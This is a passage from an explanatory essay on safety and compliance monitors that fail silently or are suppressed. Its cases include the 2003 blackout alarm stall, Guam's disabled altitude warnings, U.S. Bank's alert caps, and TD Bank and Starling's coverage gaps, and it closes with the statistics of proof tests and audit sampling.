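| 15:19 | Alarm program still frozen after the restart | The neighbour calls again, with confirmation from the site |
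| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips | Calls from power plants and the regional coordinator from 15:35 |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line trips and stays out | The neighbour reports it at 15:45 |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star line trips, starting the wider cascade | No time left to prevent it |

The neighbour was American Electric Power (AEP), which owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line. When AEP first called, FirstEnergy's operator had seen no sign of a trip. Staff discussed the call at 14:51 and were concerned that they had no record of the event, but did not pursue it. At 15:19 AEP reported that its substation equipment had confirmed the trip. The operator replied that FirstEnergy had received no alarms and therefore saw no problem.

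The absence of alarms was falsely reassuring, and FirstEnergy's staff had reason to distrust it because the alarm program had failed before. One operator later told investigators that such failures were not unusual.

The silent alarms seem to have misled AEP as well. A minute after the second call, AEP decided to treat the recordings from its own substation as a "fluke" and began looking for a fault in its equipment. It apparently started to doubt its working instruments because the other company, whose alarms were not working, disagreed with the readings.

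More calls came in from 15:35. A power plant reported voltage spikes, the Perry nuclear plant reported a spike on its main transformer, and another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened near Perry. The operators began to suspect a problem but thought it was on somebody else's network. At 15:42 one of them told the support staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that "we've got something seriously sick". There is no indication that he told the other operators then. At 15:56 FirstEnergy's staff still believed that AEP must have suffered the main losses.

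Some reports also contained mistakes. A tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree and reported it at 15:45, but named the wrong line. The operator could see power flowing on the line they named, so the report of a real fault seemed false.

The Task Force considered poor information sharing among FirstEnergy's operators the most critical reason for the delay. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those responsible for transmission lines. Each kept a separate handwritten log, and there was no wall map of the grid to show everyone which lines were out. Each caller reported a small part of what was happening, and nobody in the control room combined the reports in time.

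### How far the dead alarms caused the blackout

The first three lines tripped because they touched trees that had grown too tall beneath them, and the first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Alarms would not have prevented these trips, but an alarm when the first line tripped at 15:05 could have alerted the operators that the grid had become vulnerable. Until then, the grid could withstand the loss of any single line or generator that investigators tested. Once it no longer could, industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to make it secure again.

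Investigators estimated that the operators could have averted the blackout by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped. Working alarms would therefore have given them up to an hour to act.

The operators probably would not have used it. They had no simulator training for emergencies, and the company had no automatic scheme for cutting demand and did not routinely calculate the effect of losing another line. Staff recognised the danger at about 15:45 but still cut off no customers, although by then it may have been too late. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the industry body that wrote the grid's operating rules, argues against listing "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It blames the decisions and omissions of the people and organisations involved. That is fair if those decisions include running a control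 room whose alarms could stop without notice.

FirstEnergy's regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, should have provided a second check. It used a program called a state estimator to combine measurements into a consistent picture of the grid and work out what would happen if another line failed. At 12:15 the program produced a result with too much error. To find the fault, an analyst stopped the program from running automatically every five minutes. The analyst fixed the fault but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

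Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the program then failed because its data still showed another line as in service, though that line had tripped at 14:02. The program did not run automatically again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. The coordinator also received alarms for switches opening on FirstEnergy's network, but its staff had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they missed the alarms. The coordinator's check on FirstEnergy therefore failed on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons.

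### The low-altitude warning at Guam

In the early hours of 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 from Seoul was approaching Guam when it hit Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its investigation in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down at the correct angle, was out of service for rebuilding, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying above a set altitude until they passed each point on the approach. The captain had mentioned in his briefing that the glideslope was out, but in the last few minutes the crew disagreed about whether it was working.

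The minimum safe altitude warning system is software in air traffic radar computers that compares each aircraft's reported altitude with a map of the terrain. If an aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the system alerts the controller on screen and by sound. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed it at Guam in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar.

In March 1993 staff prepared new settings that suppressed all alerts within 54 miles. Alerts remained active only in a one-mile-wide ring at the outer edge, about 3.6% of the original area. Guam is about 30 miles long and the radar was on the island, so the ring covered none of the island. The system could still warn about aircraft far out at sea but not about one approaching a hill near the runway.

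NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a short document in the investigation's files, describes the change as "neither a fluke nor a malfunction". The change was meant to remove numerous nuisance alerts. Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its Technical Center had reportedly agreed to it until they found something better, but nobody had documented the agreement. When the NTSB asked for the reasons, the FAA could not give them.

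The restricted version went into operation in February 1995 and remained in use for two and a half years. The FAA had two good opportunities to question it:

- **July 1995:** FAA evaluators noted the restriction in a report on the Guam facility, but only as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. The FAA later explained that it had no established policy for operating these warnings. The evaluators also wrote that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots and others about the restriction, but investigators could not find one.
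- **April 1996:** New software went into operation with the same restriction. A second evaluation a year later did not mention it.

An existing FAA order allowed staff to switch off the warnings temporarily when continued use would harm operational priorities, and called for a brief written report to the air traffic directorate. At the public hearing, FAA managers described the system as safety-critical and testified that passing on one of its alerts could have the same priority as keeping aircraft apart. The evaluators had noted the suppression without acting on it.

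### What the board concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the captain did not properly brief or fly the approach and the other two crew members did not effectively check what he was doing. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to these failures. The board also listed the FAA's intentional suppression of the warning, and its poor management of the system, as contributing to the accident. *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the FAA's reproduction of the board's findings, also lists inadequate quality assurance by the FAA.

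The FAA's own account of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, describes the suppression more gently. It cites "reliability concerns" and omits the word "intentional" and the criticism of the agency's management. The nuisance alerts were a real problem, but they do not explain why a temporary setting stayed in place until an aircraft crashed.

Even if an alert had sounded, it would have had to reach the crew in time. The radar controller had already passed the flight to the airport tower and could no longer speak to it directly, so he would have had to call the tower, whose controller would then have had to warn the pilots. Without an alert, nobody on the ground was monitoring the aircraft's altitude. The radar controller was busy with other duties, and the tower's new radar displays were not yet certified for use.

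A second warning system at Guam was still active, but it gave only a visual alert and used less detailed rules for aircraft on approach. Its warning appeared about six seconds before the crash, which left almost no time for two controllers to relay it. A record of the alert would therefore be poor evidence that the warning worked, because the alert also had to come early enough for someone to act on it.

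The FAA restored the main system 17 days after the crash by adjusting its settings. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alerts a day, which the FAA was still working to reduce. The chronology gives no count for the period before the restriction, so the severity of the original problem is hard to judge. But the repair shows that the FAA could reduce nuisance alerts without suppressing warnings over the whole island.

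### A dead monitor and a filtered one

Nobody at FirstEnergy chose to stop the alarms or knew that they had stopped. At Guam, staff in at least three FAA offices had reportedly agreed to the restriction, and evaluators later recorded it. Knowing about the gap was therefore not enough to close it, because someone also had to be responsible for closing it by a deadline.

The two cases also call for different tests. A program that checked whether the Guam software was running would have found nothing wrong, because the software was following its settings. But flying an aircraft below the safe altitude in good weather would have revealed the missing alert. After the crash, the FAA did this at 23 sites and found an area in Florence, South Carolina, where the warnings were suppressed without anyone's knowledge, according to the NTSB chronology. A separate check of all 193 sites found that staff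 at Fayetteville, North Carolina, had not adapted the settings to a new radar.

Until then, inspectors commissioning a new radar did not have to test the altitude warning. The FAA began requiring a test flight and a ground check before a new radar entered service and periodically afterwards.

### Heartbeats, watchdogs and proof tests

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It classifies failures by whether they leave a system unable to protect people and whether the system can detect them. A dangerous undetected failure, such as the stalling of FirstEnergy's alarm program, removes the protection and stays hidden until someone tests the equipment or needs it in an emergency.

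A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals while it is working. A watchdog is a timer or separate program that raises an alarm or restarts the first program if the heartbeat does not arrive. A watchdog expecting a heartbeat every minute could have alerted FirstEnergy's operators to the stall at around 14:15.

NERC later required such a check in *TOP-010-1*, under which grid operators must have a monitor that notifies staff when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples. NERC removed the word "independent" from a draft of the rule, so the monitor may be part of the same control system as the alarm processor, but the two must not fail at the same time.

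A heartbeat can continue after alarm processing has stalled if a separate part of the program sends it. FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics had a similar weakness, since they showed that the processes were running but not that alarms were getting through. A better heartbeat would depend on alarms being fully processed. For example, the system could create a harmless test event every minute, and the watchdog could check that the resulting alarm reached the operators' screen.

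A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal failures that automatic checks miss. It should cover the whole chain from the sensor to the person who must respond. The FAA's low flights tested the altitude warning this way. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* allows a weaker test, listing system specifications among the acceptable evidence that an operator has an alarm process monitor. A specification can show that the company bought or built a monitor, but not that it works today.

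### How often a hidden failure will matter

The value of a proof test depends on how long a fault can stay hidden. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. Assume λ is constant and that each test finds any fault, which staff then repair at once. At t hours after a test, the probability that the equipment has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

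The probability rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so it averages about λT/2. Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the equipment has to work. The formula also follows from the fact that a fault is equally likely to occur at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

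Suppose the failure rate λ is 0.00001 per hour, or one failure in about 11 years of operation. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and λT is 0.0876. The average probability of failure on demand is about half of that, or 4.4%, so the equipment would not work in about one emergency in 23. With weekly tests, T is 168 hours and the probability falls to about 0.08%.

Another option is to install two channels, either of which can raise the alarm. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval, or 0.26% for yearly tests. Squaring the single-channel average of 4.4% would give only 0.19%, which is too low because both channels' failure probabilities peak at the same time, just before the next test.

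Real channels can also share a cause of failure, such as a power supply, a software fault or a technician's mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and write β for the share of failures that affect both channels. The probability then becomes about

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

If β is 10%, the first term is 0.21% and the second is 0.44%, for a total of 0.65%.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand |
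|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 4.4% |
| One channel, weekly test | 0.08% |
| Two independent channels, yearly test | 0.26% |
| Two channels with 10% shared failures, yearly test | 0.65% |

Only a tenth of the failures are shared, but they account for about two-thirds of the last figure. In this example, testing one channel weekly is about eight times as effective as testing two yearly. β can also be far higher than 10%. At FirstEnergy, it was effectively 100% for a stalled alarm program, because the company's system copied the stalled program to the standby server.

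IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into safety integrity levels. For equipment that has to act only rarely, level 1 covers probabilities from 1% to 10%, level 2 from 0.1% to 1%, and level 3 from 0.01% to 0.1%. The single channel is in the level 1 range with a yearly test and in the level 3 range with a weekly test. To qualify for a level, a system must also meet the standard's requirements for design and development.

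The result depends heavily on how many faults the test can find. Suppose the weekly test finds only 90% of faults, and the other 10% stay hidden for the equipment's ten-year life. The hidden faults contribute 0.000001 × 87,600/2, or about 4.4%. This raises the total from 0.08% to about 4.5%, which removes almost all the benefit of weekly testing. Repeating FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics every week would have had this problem, because they could not detect this kind of stall at all.

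The formula also assumes that failures occur independently of emergencies. FirstEnergy's program stalled while processing an alarm, so more alarms may have given it more chances to stall. If so, the program was most likely to fail on busy days, when the operators needed it most, and an average over all days would understate the danger.

### Milford Haven and the rules for suppressing alarms

The nuisance alerts that led the FAA to restrict its warnings came from equipment that worked, so more testing would not have prevented them. Industrial plants have the same problem. In the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, a hidden fault combined with too many alarms.

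A thunderstorm had disrupted the refinery, and by the end of the morning only one unit was still running. A low-level alarm in that unit led several valves to close. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut although the control room display showed it as open, as the Belgian government's chemical risks directorate explains in *Explosion et incendies, Raffinerie Texaco*. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel with a closed outlet, and other vessels overfilled. FABIG's *Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven, UK, 24 July 1994* reports that about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited.

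*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by the British safety regulator HSE, lists too many alarms among the problems because they made the operators' response less effective. The control panel graphics also lacked an overview of the process. Operators therefore had a false reading of the valve, many alarms to work through, and no good way to see how they were related. The explosion injured 26 people, and the fires burned for two days, according to Process Engineering's *Lightning strike leads to fines* (2000).

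In its summary of the lessons, IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, recommends limiting alarms to a number the operator can effectively monitor and documenting the response to each. The accident helped prompt EEMUA 191, a British industry guide to alarm systems first published in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014.

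All three treat suppression as part of alarm management, which starts with deciding whether an alarm should exist at all. The plant's staff review each alarm and record its cause, the consequence of ignoring it, what the operator should do, and how much time the operator has to do it. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal should not be an alarm. Removing it permanently requires a formal change with a documented reason and approval.

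For alarms worth keeping, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 distinguish three ways of suppressing them:

- **Shelving:** An operator temporarily hides an alarm that is causing a nuisance. The system lists it as shelved, and a time limit or similar control ensures that it comes back.
- **Suppression by design:** Engineers program the system to hide an alarm in conditions where it has no meaning, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off. They have to justify and test the rule beforehand.
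- **Out of service:** Staff disable an alarm, usually for maintenance. This requires authorisation and a record, and another form of protection where the risk calls for it.

The Guam restriction would have failed these requirements. Its users called it temporary, but it had no expiry date. There was no record of the agreement, and the FAA provided no adequate substitute for the lost warnings. The restriction also suppressed far more than the nuisance alerts. A rule limited to the places and flight paths that produced false alerts might have been justifiable, but the FAA would still have needed to check that a dangerous approach could trigger a warning.

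These procedures work best when people can list the alarms and decide on each rule in advance. A filter that uses a statistical model may close thousands of different alerts without a separate rule for each. The operator can record who approved the model and for how long, but that record will not show which real anomalies the model closes.

### Monitors that keep running and get it wrong

The probability formulas cover equipment that works until it breaks. IEC 61508 applies failure rates such as λ to random hardware faults. It treats software faults as systematic, because the same conditions produce the same failure every time, and addresses them through development and testing methods. So even for FirstEnergy's stalled program, λ is at best a rough guide to how long a fault might stay hidden.

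A heartbeat is even less useful for a model that keeps running but gives wrong results. The Midwest ISO had a tool that monitored important groups of lines for possible overloads. After the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05, the tool still treated it as in service, so it did not predict that losing the Hanna–Juniper line would overload another. Hanna–Juniper tripped at 15:32. A heartbeat would have shown the tool working normally throughout.

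A model that filters alerts can fail in the same way. It may close a real alert because the attack or illness looks unlike anything in its training data, while still processing every other alert on time. A second copy of the model would make the same mistakes. A standard weekly test alert would show that alerts can still reach the screen, but it might never reveal this error. To find it, the operator needs to test the filter on known examples of the anomalies that matter, including some unlike its training data, or have people review some of the alerts it has closed.

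## U.S. Bank: thresholds set by staffing, and tests of what fell below them

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, had investigators review samples of the alerts that fell just below its thresholds. For four of its monitoring rules, between 30% and 80% of the sampled alerts merited a report to the authorities. The bank could not investigate more alerts without more staff, and it ended the tests in 2012.

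### From transaction to report

The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to look for signs of money laundering. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Act's rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. It sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts that raised the suspicion.

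U.S. Bank began monitoring transactions with a commercial program called SearchSpace in 2004. The *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in a 2018 settlement, describes the two tools that the bank ran on SearchSpace. The Security Blanket scored each month's transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. The Queries were rules that searched for particular signs of suspicious activity. Investigators examined the resulting alerts and either closed them or filed a report. A report records a suspicion and does not prove a crime, so a "real" alert here means one that merited a report.

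### Capping the alerts

U.S. Bank fixed the number of alerts instead of raising one for every transaction above a certain risk score. The software's vendor had recommended this for the Security Blanket, and the bank cut the monthly number from a high of 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. It also capped the alerts from the six Queries, out of 22, that raised the most.

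When the number of alerts is fixed, the threshold rises whenever activity increases. If suspicious activity doubles, investigators still see 500 alerts, and the additional cases are discarded. The queue looks stable, and the alerts in it are more likely to be real because only the highest-scoring alerts reach investigators.

The bank said it reduced the Security Blanket alerts because the Queries were better at detecting suspicious activity. Favoring the more effective alerts is a sensible way to divide a fixed number of investigators, and the public health team at Delphi also reviewed only the top of a ranked list. But this does not explain why the bank also capped the most productive Queries, or why it kept so few investigators. It had 25 to 30 for much of the period, and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

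The bank acknowledged in documents from as early as 2005 that staffing increasingly determined the limits. In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme told the chief compliance officer that reports for the year would be 47% higher than in 2007 and law enforcement inquiries 123% higher, while staff had grown by 15.6%. The following year, employees proposed a database that would raise about 340 alerts a month on customers named in subpoenas and other legal demands. The officer replied that this was not practical until the bank had staff to work on the alerts.

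FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes two further filters. If an account had raised an alert in the previous 90 days, the Queries could not raise another, even if the first alert had led to a report. Such a rule can save investigators from reading about the same event twice, but a limited review of three Queries in 2013 found that this one had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. The bank also selected only some wire-transfer alerts for investigation. In June 2013, wire-transfer alerts covered more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

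### What the tests found

In below-threshold testing, a bank samples alerts from just below the threshold and gives them to investigators as if they had passed. Few of these alerts should merit a report, and if many do, the threshold is too high.

U.S. Bank ran these tests each month on items less than 10% outside the threshold. According to the December 2009 memo, 17 of the 47 items tested by that October had led to reports. The memo gives this rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that the four Queries tested had average rates between 30% and 80% over the past year. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50% for the same year.

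In about 2014, a consultant got a similar result when it sampled 68 accounts that the Queries had flagged the year before but that had fallen below the alert limits. It could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%).

These samples were small, but the misses were so common that the sample size hardly mattered. If the 47 items were a fair sample of those near the threshold, 17 misses are consistent with a true rate of about 24% to 50%, and even 24% would have been a strong reason to lower the threshold.

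### Why the bank stopped testing

Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank did not have the staff to investigate the extra alerts. In about April 2012, the bank stopped testing what fell below the thresholds. Its parent later admitted that the bank did so mainly because the tests kept turning up high rates of suspicious activity that it was not addressing.

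The committee's minutes gave a different reason, which was that most customers whose activity merited a report would eventually rise above the threshold and be reviewed in the normal way. The employee who had developed this argument acknowledged that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had moved above the threshold. The argument also did not account for the delay, during which a customer could keep moving money. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

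An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the monitoring on staff size. The officials did not disclose that they were doing this, even when asked about alert management. The officer who wrote the 2009 memo later described the programme as an attempt to use "smoke and mirrors" on the regulator.

The OCC had also recommended an independent validation of SearchSpace. The employee who managed the system wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring him that he was not validating anything. The manager explained that a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

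The caps came to light after a new OCC examiner, who had once worked at the bank, began asking about its alerts in February 2014. People can easily end a sampling programme if they control it and would have to pay to act on its findings. An operator can guard against this by agreeing in advance what result will trigger a change and by sending the results to someone outside the department.

### The look-back

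Under a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank had to re-examine old transactions. It reanalysed six-month periods without the old restrictions, which produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million. FinCEN breaks the reports down by cause:

| Gap in monitoring | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | 987 | over $220 million |
| Queries, in a separate review | 541 | over $90 million |
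| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | over $380 million |
| Transfers through Western Union | 431 | over $12 million |

The first two rows, which FinCEN attributes to alert suppression, account for 72% of the reports, but the 162 reports on high-risk customers and cash vaults cover more than half of the money. A miss rate that counts every missed report equally would give those 162 reports little weight.

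About 1 in 11 of the additional alerts led to a report, a much lower rate than in the below-threshold tests. Those tests covered only four Queries and only the items closest to the threshold, where suspicious activity was probably most common. Applying their 50% rate to everything the bank had discarded would have greatly overstated the number of missed reports. But the look-back covered only part of the period when the restrictions applied, so the total number of missed reports was probably well above 2,121.

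In February 2018 the parent company agreed to a penalty of $528 million, including $75 million that the OCC (2018) imposed for the deficiencies cited in its 2015 order. By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements, and 228 of its employees investigated alerts as part of their jobs.

### TD Bank and Starling: gaps in coverage

Below-threshold testing works only for events that have a score. At TD Bank, the tenth largest American bank, 92% of transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, never entered the monitoring system between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024). Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, one of them with the help of five employees. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024.

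One large gap involved the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that carries wages, bill payments and other transfers between American banks. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the monitoring system lacked the codes to recognise 98% of domestic ACH transactions. Employees had noticed the gap in 2012 and proposed a rule to cover it, but a senior manager rejected the proposal. An internal assessment in 2017 recorded that nobody was monitoring these transactions. Later assessments reported that the system covered ACH payments, though it covered only the small international share. The error persisted because the bank never tested which types of transaction the system monitored.

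Even when a bank has rules for a type of transaction, those rules can miss almost all suspicious activity. Customers could send at most $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days through Zelle, a payment service. TD Bank monitored Zelle with rules designed for wire transfers, one of which could raise an alert only when incoming transfers totalled at least $10,000 in five business days. The bank expected these rules to raise fewer than ten alerts a month. In 2021 an analyst looking into possible human trafficking found many accounts that had used Zelle and similar services. The system had raised no alerts about the activity, and the case had reached the analyst only because another employee had referred it manually.

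The scale of the gap became clear in 2023, when TD Bank compared its old monitoring system with a planned replacement. One presentation to executives included an estimate that the new system would cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month. A bank could check for such a gap at any time by comparing, for each type of transaction, the transactions in its accounts with those that reach the monitoring system. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

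British banks must not deal with people under financial sanctions, whom the government names on a public list. Starling, a British bank that operates through a phone app, checked its customers against only part of that list. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a wrong setting from July 2017 meant that Starling compared customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or residence, who were 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, or about 1.3%.

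Starling found the error in January 2023, after the system had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. Nobody had questioned the lack of alerts because the bank had no formal method for testing the system and no management figures on alert numbers. The FCA had given the bank a reason to check in March 2021, when it wrote that Starling was screening only against people with known links to the UK.

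After correcting the setting, Starling rescreened its 3.5 million customers and received about 48,000 alerts. It found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account. If the bank had entered a test customer with the name of a listed person who had no British connection, it would have found the fault within a day or two, or within two weeks at its usual screening interval. The FCA fined Starling £29 million, partly for opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

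### How large a sample has to be

Suppose that an operator does have a complete discard pile and wants to estimate how many real alerts it contains. The simplest method is a random audit, in which every closed alert has the same chance of selection and a person reviews those selected as if they had never been closed. If the miss rate, the share of closed alerts that are real, is p, the probability that n random items contain no miss is about

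(1 − p)^n.

A 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean sample just 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a random sample of 500 items contains no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

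In the earlier worked example, the filter closed about 9,500 alerts in a day, 5 of them real, and passed 94 real alerts to reviewers. If the miss rate were 0.6%, about 57 of the closed alerts would be real, and the filter would have passed only 94 of 151 real alerts, a sensitivity of 62%. Its true sensitivity is 95%, but reviewers who found no real alerts in a sample of 500 closed ones could not tell which figure was right. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

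| Size of random sample | Chance of finding no miss when the pile hides 5 | Misses that a clean sample still allows | Lowest sensitivity it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 285 | 25% |
| 500 | 76% | 57 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 29 | 77% |
| 2,000 | 31% | 14 | 87% |

A reviewer who opens 100 closed alerts and finds no misses has therefore learned very little. If the pile contained 5 misses, a sample of 100 would include none of them 95% of the time, and it could still include none if the pile contained more than 200. In a sample of 500, finding one miss instead of none would raise the upper bound on the miss rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%, or 90 misses in the pile.

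To rule out 5 or more misses with 95% confidence, the operator would need a sample of about 4,300 of the pile's 9,500 items, or 45%, with no misses in it. If the pile contained 5 misses, the probability that all of them were in the unsampled part would be about (1 − 4,300/9,500)^5, or 5%. The rule of three would give a sample of 5,700, because it treats the pile as infinitely large and so ignores that each item reviewed leaves fewer items that could be misses.

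Few operators could review that many every day, but they can combine samples over time. Reviewing 500 closures a day for 30 days gives a sample of 15,000, in which about 8 misses would be expected. Finding 8 would put the number of misses between about 2 and 10 a day, and the sensitivity between 90% and 98%. This estimate is useful if the miss rate has stayed roughly constant. The extra work is considerable, since the reviewers in the example would handle 1,094 alerts a day instead of 594, but that is still about a ninth of what they would handle without the filter.

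The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every miss they see. If they recognise only 80%, the bound for a clean sample of 500 rises from 57 misses to about 71. Reviewers do overlook misses. In 2011 a U.S. Bank analyst investigated an alert on an account belonging to the brother of Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal payday-lending business and was convicted of money laundering and other crimes in 2017. The analyst asked the branch about the transactions but, as the deadline approached, closed the alert without filing a report or getting an explanation. A bank can roughly estimate how often reviewers make such mistakes by having a second reviewer check some of the sampled alerts. Mixing the sampled closures into the normal queue also helps, because reviewers then do not know which alerts the filter has already dismissed.

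The number 3 is also useful for judging whether a lack of alerts could be due to chance. If a monitor normally raises an average of three independent alerts a week, the probability of a week with none is e^(−3), or about 5%. The probability of two such weeks in a row is about 1 in 400. An operator who knew the normal rate could set an alarm for too few alerts. This would have been a simple safeguard at Starling if its system had previously raised alerts at a steady rate.

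### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most of the alerts reviewed in a random audit are very unlikely to be real. Stratified sampling divides the alerts into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. U.S. Bank's tests were an extreme version of this, since they sampled only the stratum nearest the threshold.

Suppose the 9,504 closed alerts in the example have scores, and 4 of the 5 misses are among the 950 closest to the threshold. The other 8,554 contain one miss. The operator can review 500 alerts in total.

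| Reviewed near the threshold | Reviewed elsewhere | Chance of finding at least one miss | Misses elsewhere that a clean sample still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 24% | 57 |
| 200 | 300 | 63% | 86 |
| 400 | 100 | 89% | 257 |

The first row has the same proportions as a simple random sample. Doing most of the reviews near the threshold makes it much easier to find a miss, but leaves the rest of the pile almost unexamined.

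The second row is close to the best division of the sample for estimating the total number of misses. Under a standard formula, Neyman allocation, each stratum's share of the sample is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the measured quantity. For rare misses, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the miss rate. The miss rate near the threshold is 36 times the rate elsewhere, so the operator should sample that stratum about six times as heavily. The true rates are unknown at the start, but a small pilot sample can provide rough values.

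The results then need weighting. With 200 of the 950 alerts nearest the threshold reviewed, each miss found there represents 950/200, or 4.75 misses. Each miss among the 300 reviewed elsewhere represents 8,554/300, or about 28.5. Dividing the misses found by 500 would give too high a miss rate, because the sample deliberately over-represents the alerts nearest the threshold, where misses are most common.

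Stratifying by score works well only if the score predicts well where the misses are. A money launderer who has learned to look like an ordinary customer may score close to zero, and testing only near the threshold would never find them. An operator should therefore sample some cases at random from every stratum, and can also stratify by other features, such as customer type or the value at stake. At U.S. Bank, a separate stratum for high-risk customers would have given more attention to the cases involving the most money.

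### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers face the same problem in large court cases, where each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and at some point the lawyers stop reading and set the rest aside. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the documents that were set aside. The elusion rate is the share of those documents that are relevant, just as the miss rate is the share of closed alerts that should not have been closed.

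For example, suppose a review finds 20,000 relevant documents and leaves 900,000 unread. The lawyers read 1,500 of the unread documents at random and find 3 that are relevant, an elusion rate of 0.2%. This suggests that about 1,800 relevant documents remain, so the review found 20,000 of 21,800, or 92%. Lawyers call this share recall, another name for sensitivity. With only 3 relevant documents in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be from 79% to 98%.

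The elusion rate alone can be as misleading as a high negative predictive value. If the review had found only 1,000 relevant documents, the same 0.2% would mean that it had missed 1,800 of 2,800, a recall of 36%. To estimate recall, reviewers have to multiply the elusion rate by the size of the discarded pile and compare the result with the number of relevant documents they found.

Lawyers can also read the missed documents to see whether they matter. One document that contradicts a witness might justify reopening the review, while three more copies of a routine email may not. Likewise, a single miss among closed alerts can reveal a class of anomaly that the filter does not recognise.

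A collection of documents usually stays fixed once lawyers have gathered it, so a large enough elusion test can support a decision to stop reviewing. An alert filter receives new events every day, and a clean sample from last month does not cover a kind of fraud that began this week, so the operator has to keep sampling for as long as the filter is in use.

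## Sepsis alerts and drug-theft detection: performance that did not carry over to the hospital

U.S. Bank set its own thresholds and could test them on its own customers, but a hospital often buys its monitor ready-made, with accuracy figures from other hospitals' patients. In 2021 an external validation, which tests a model on patients from outside the data used to develop it, found that a sepsis monitor in use at hundreds of American hospitals was much less accurate than its developer had reported. In 2025, theft-detection software that had found every known thief in a published test apparently overlooked a nurse who was stealing fentanyl.

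### What the Epic Sepsis Model does

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment improves survival, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018 to warn doctors sooner. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. The first version is a logistic regression, which gives each input, including antibiotics, a fixed weight and turns the weighted total into a score.

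Each hospital chooses a threshold. When a patient's score reaches it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

### The validation at Michigan

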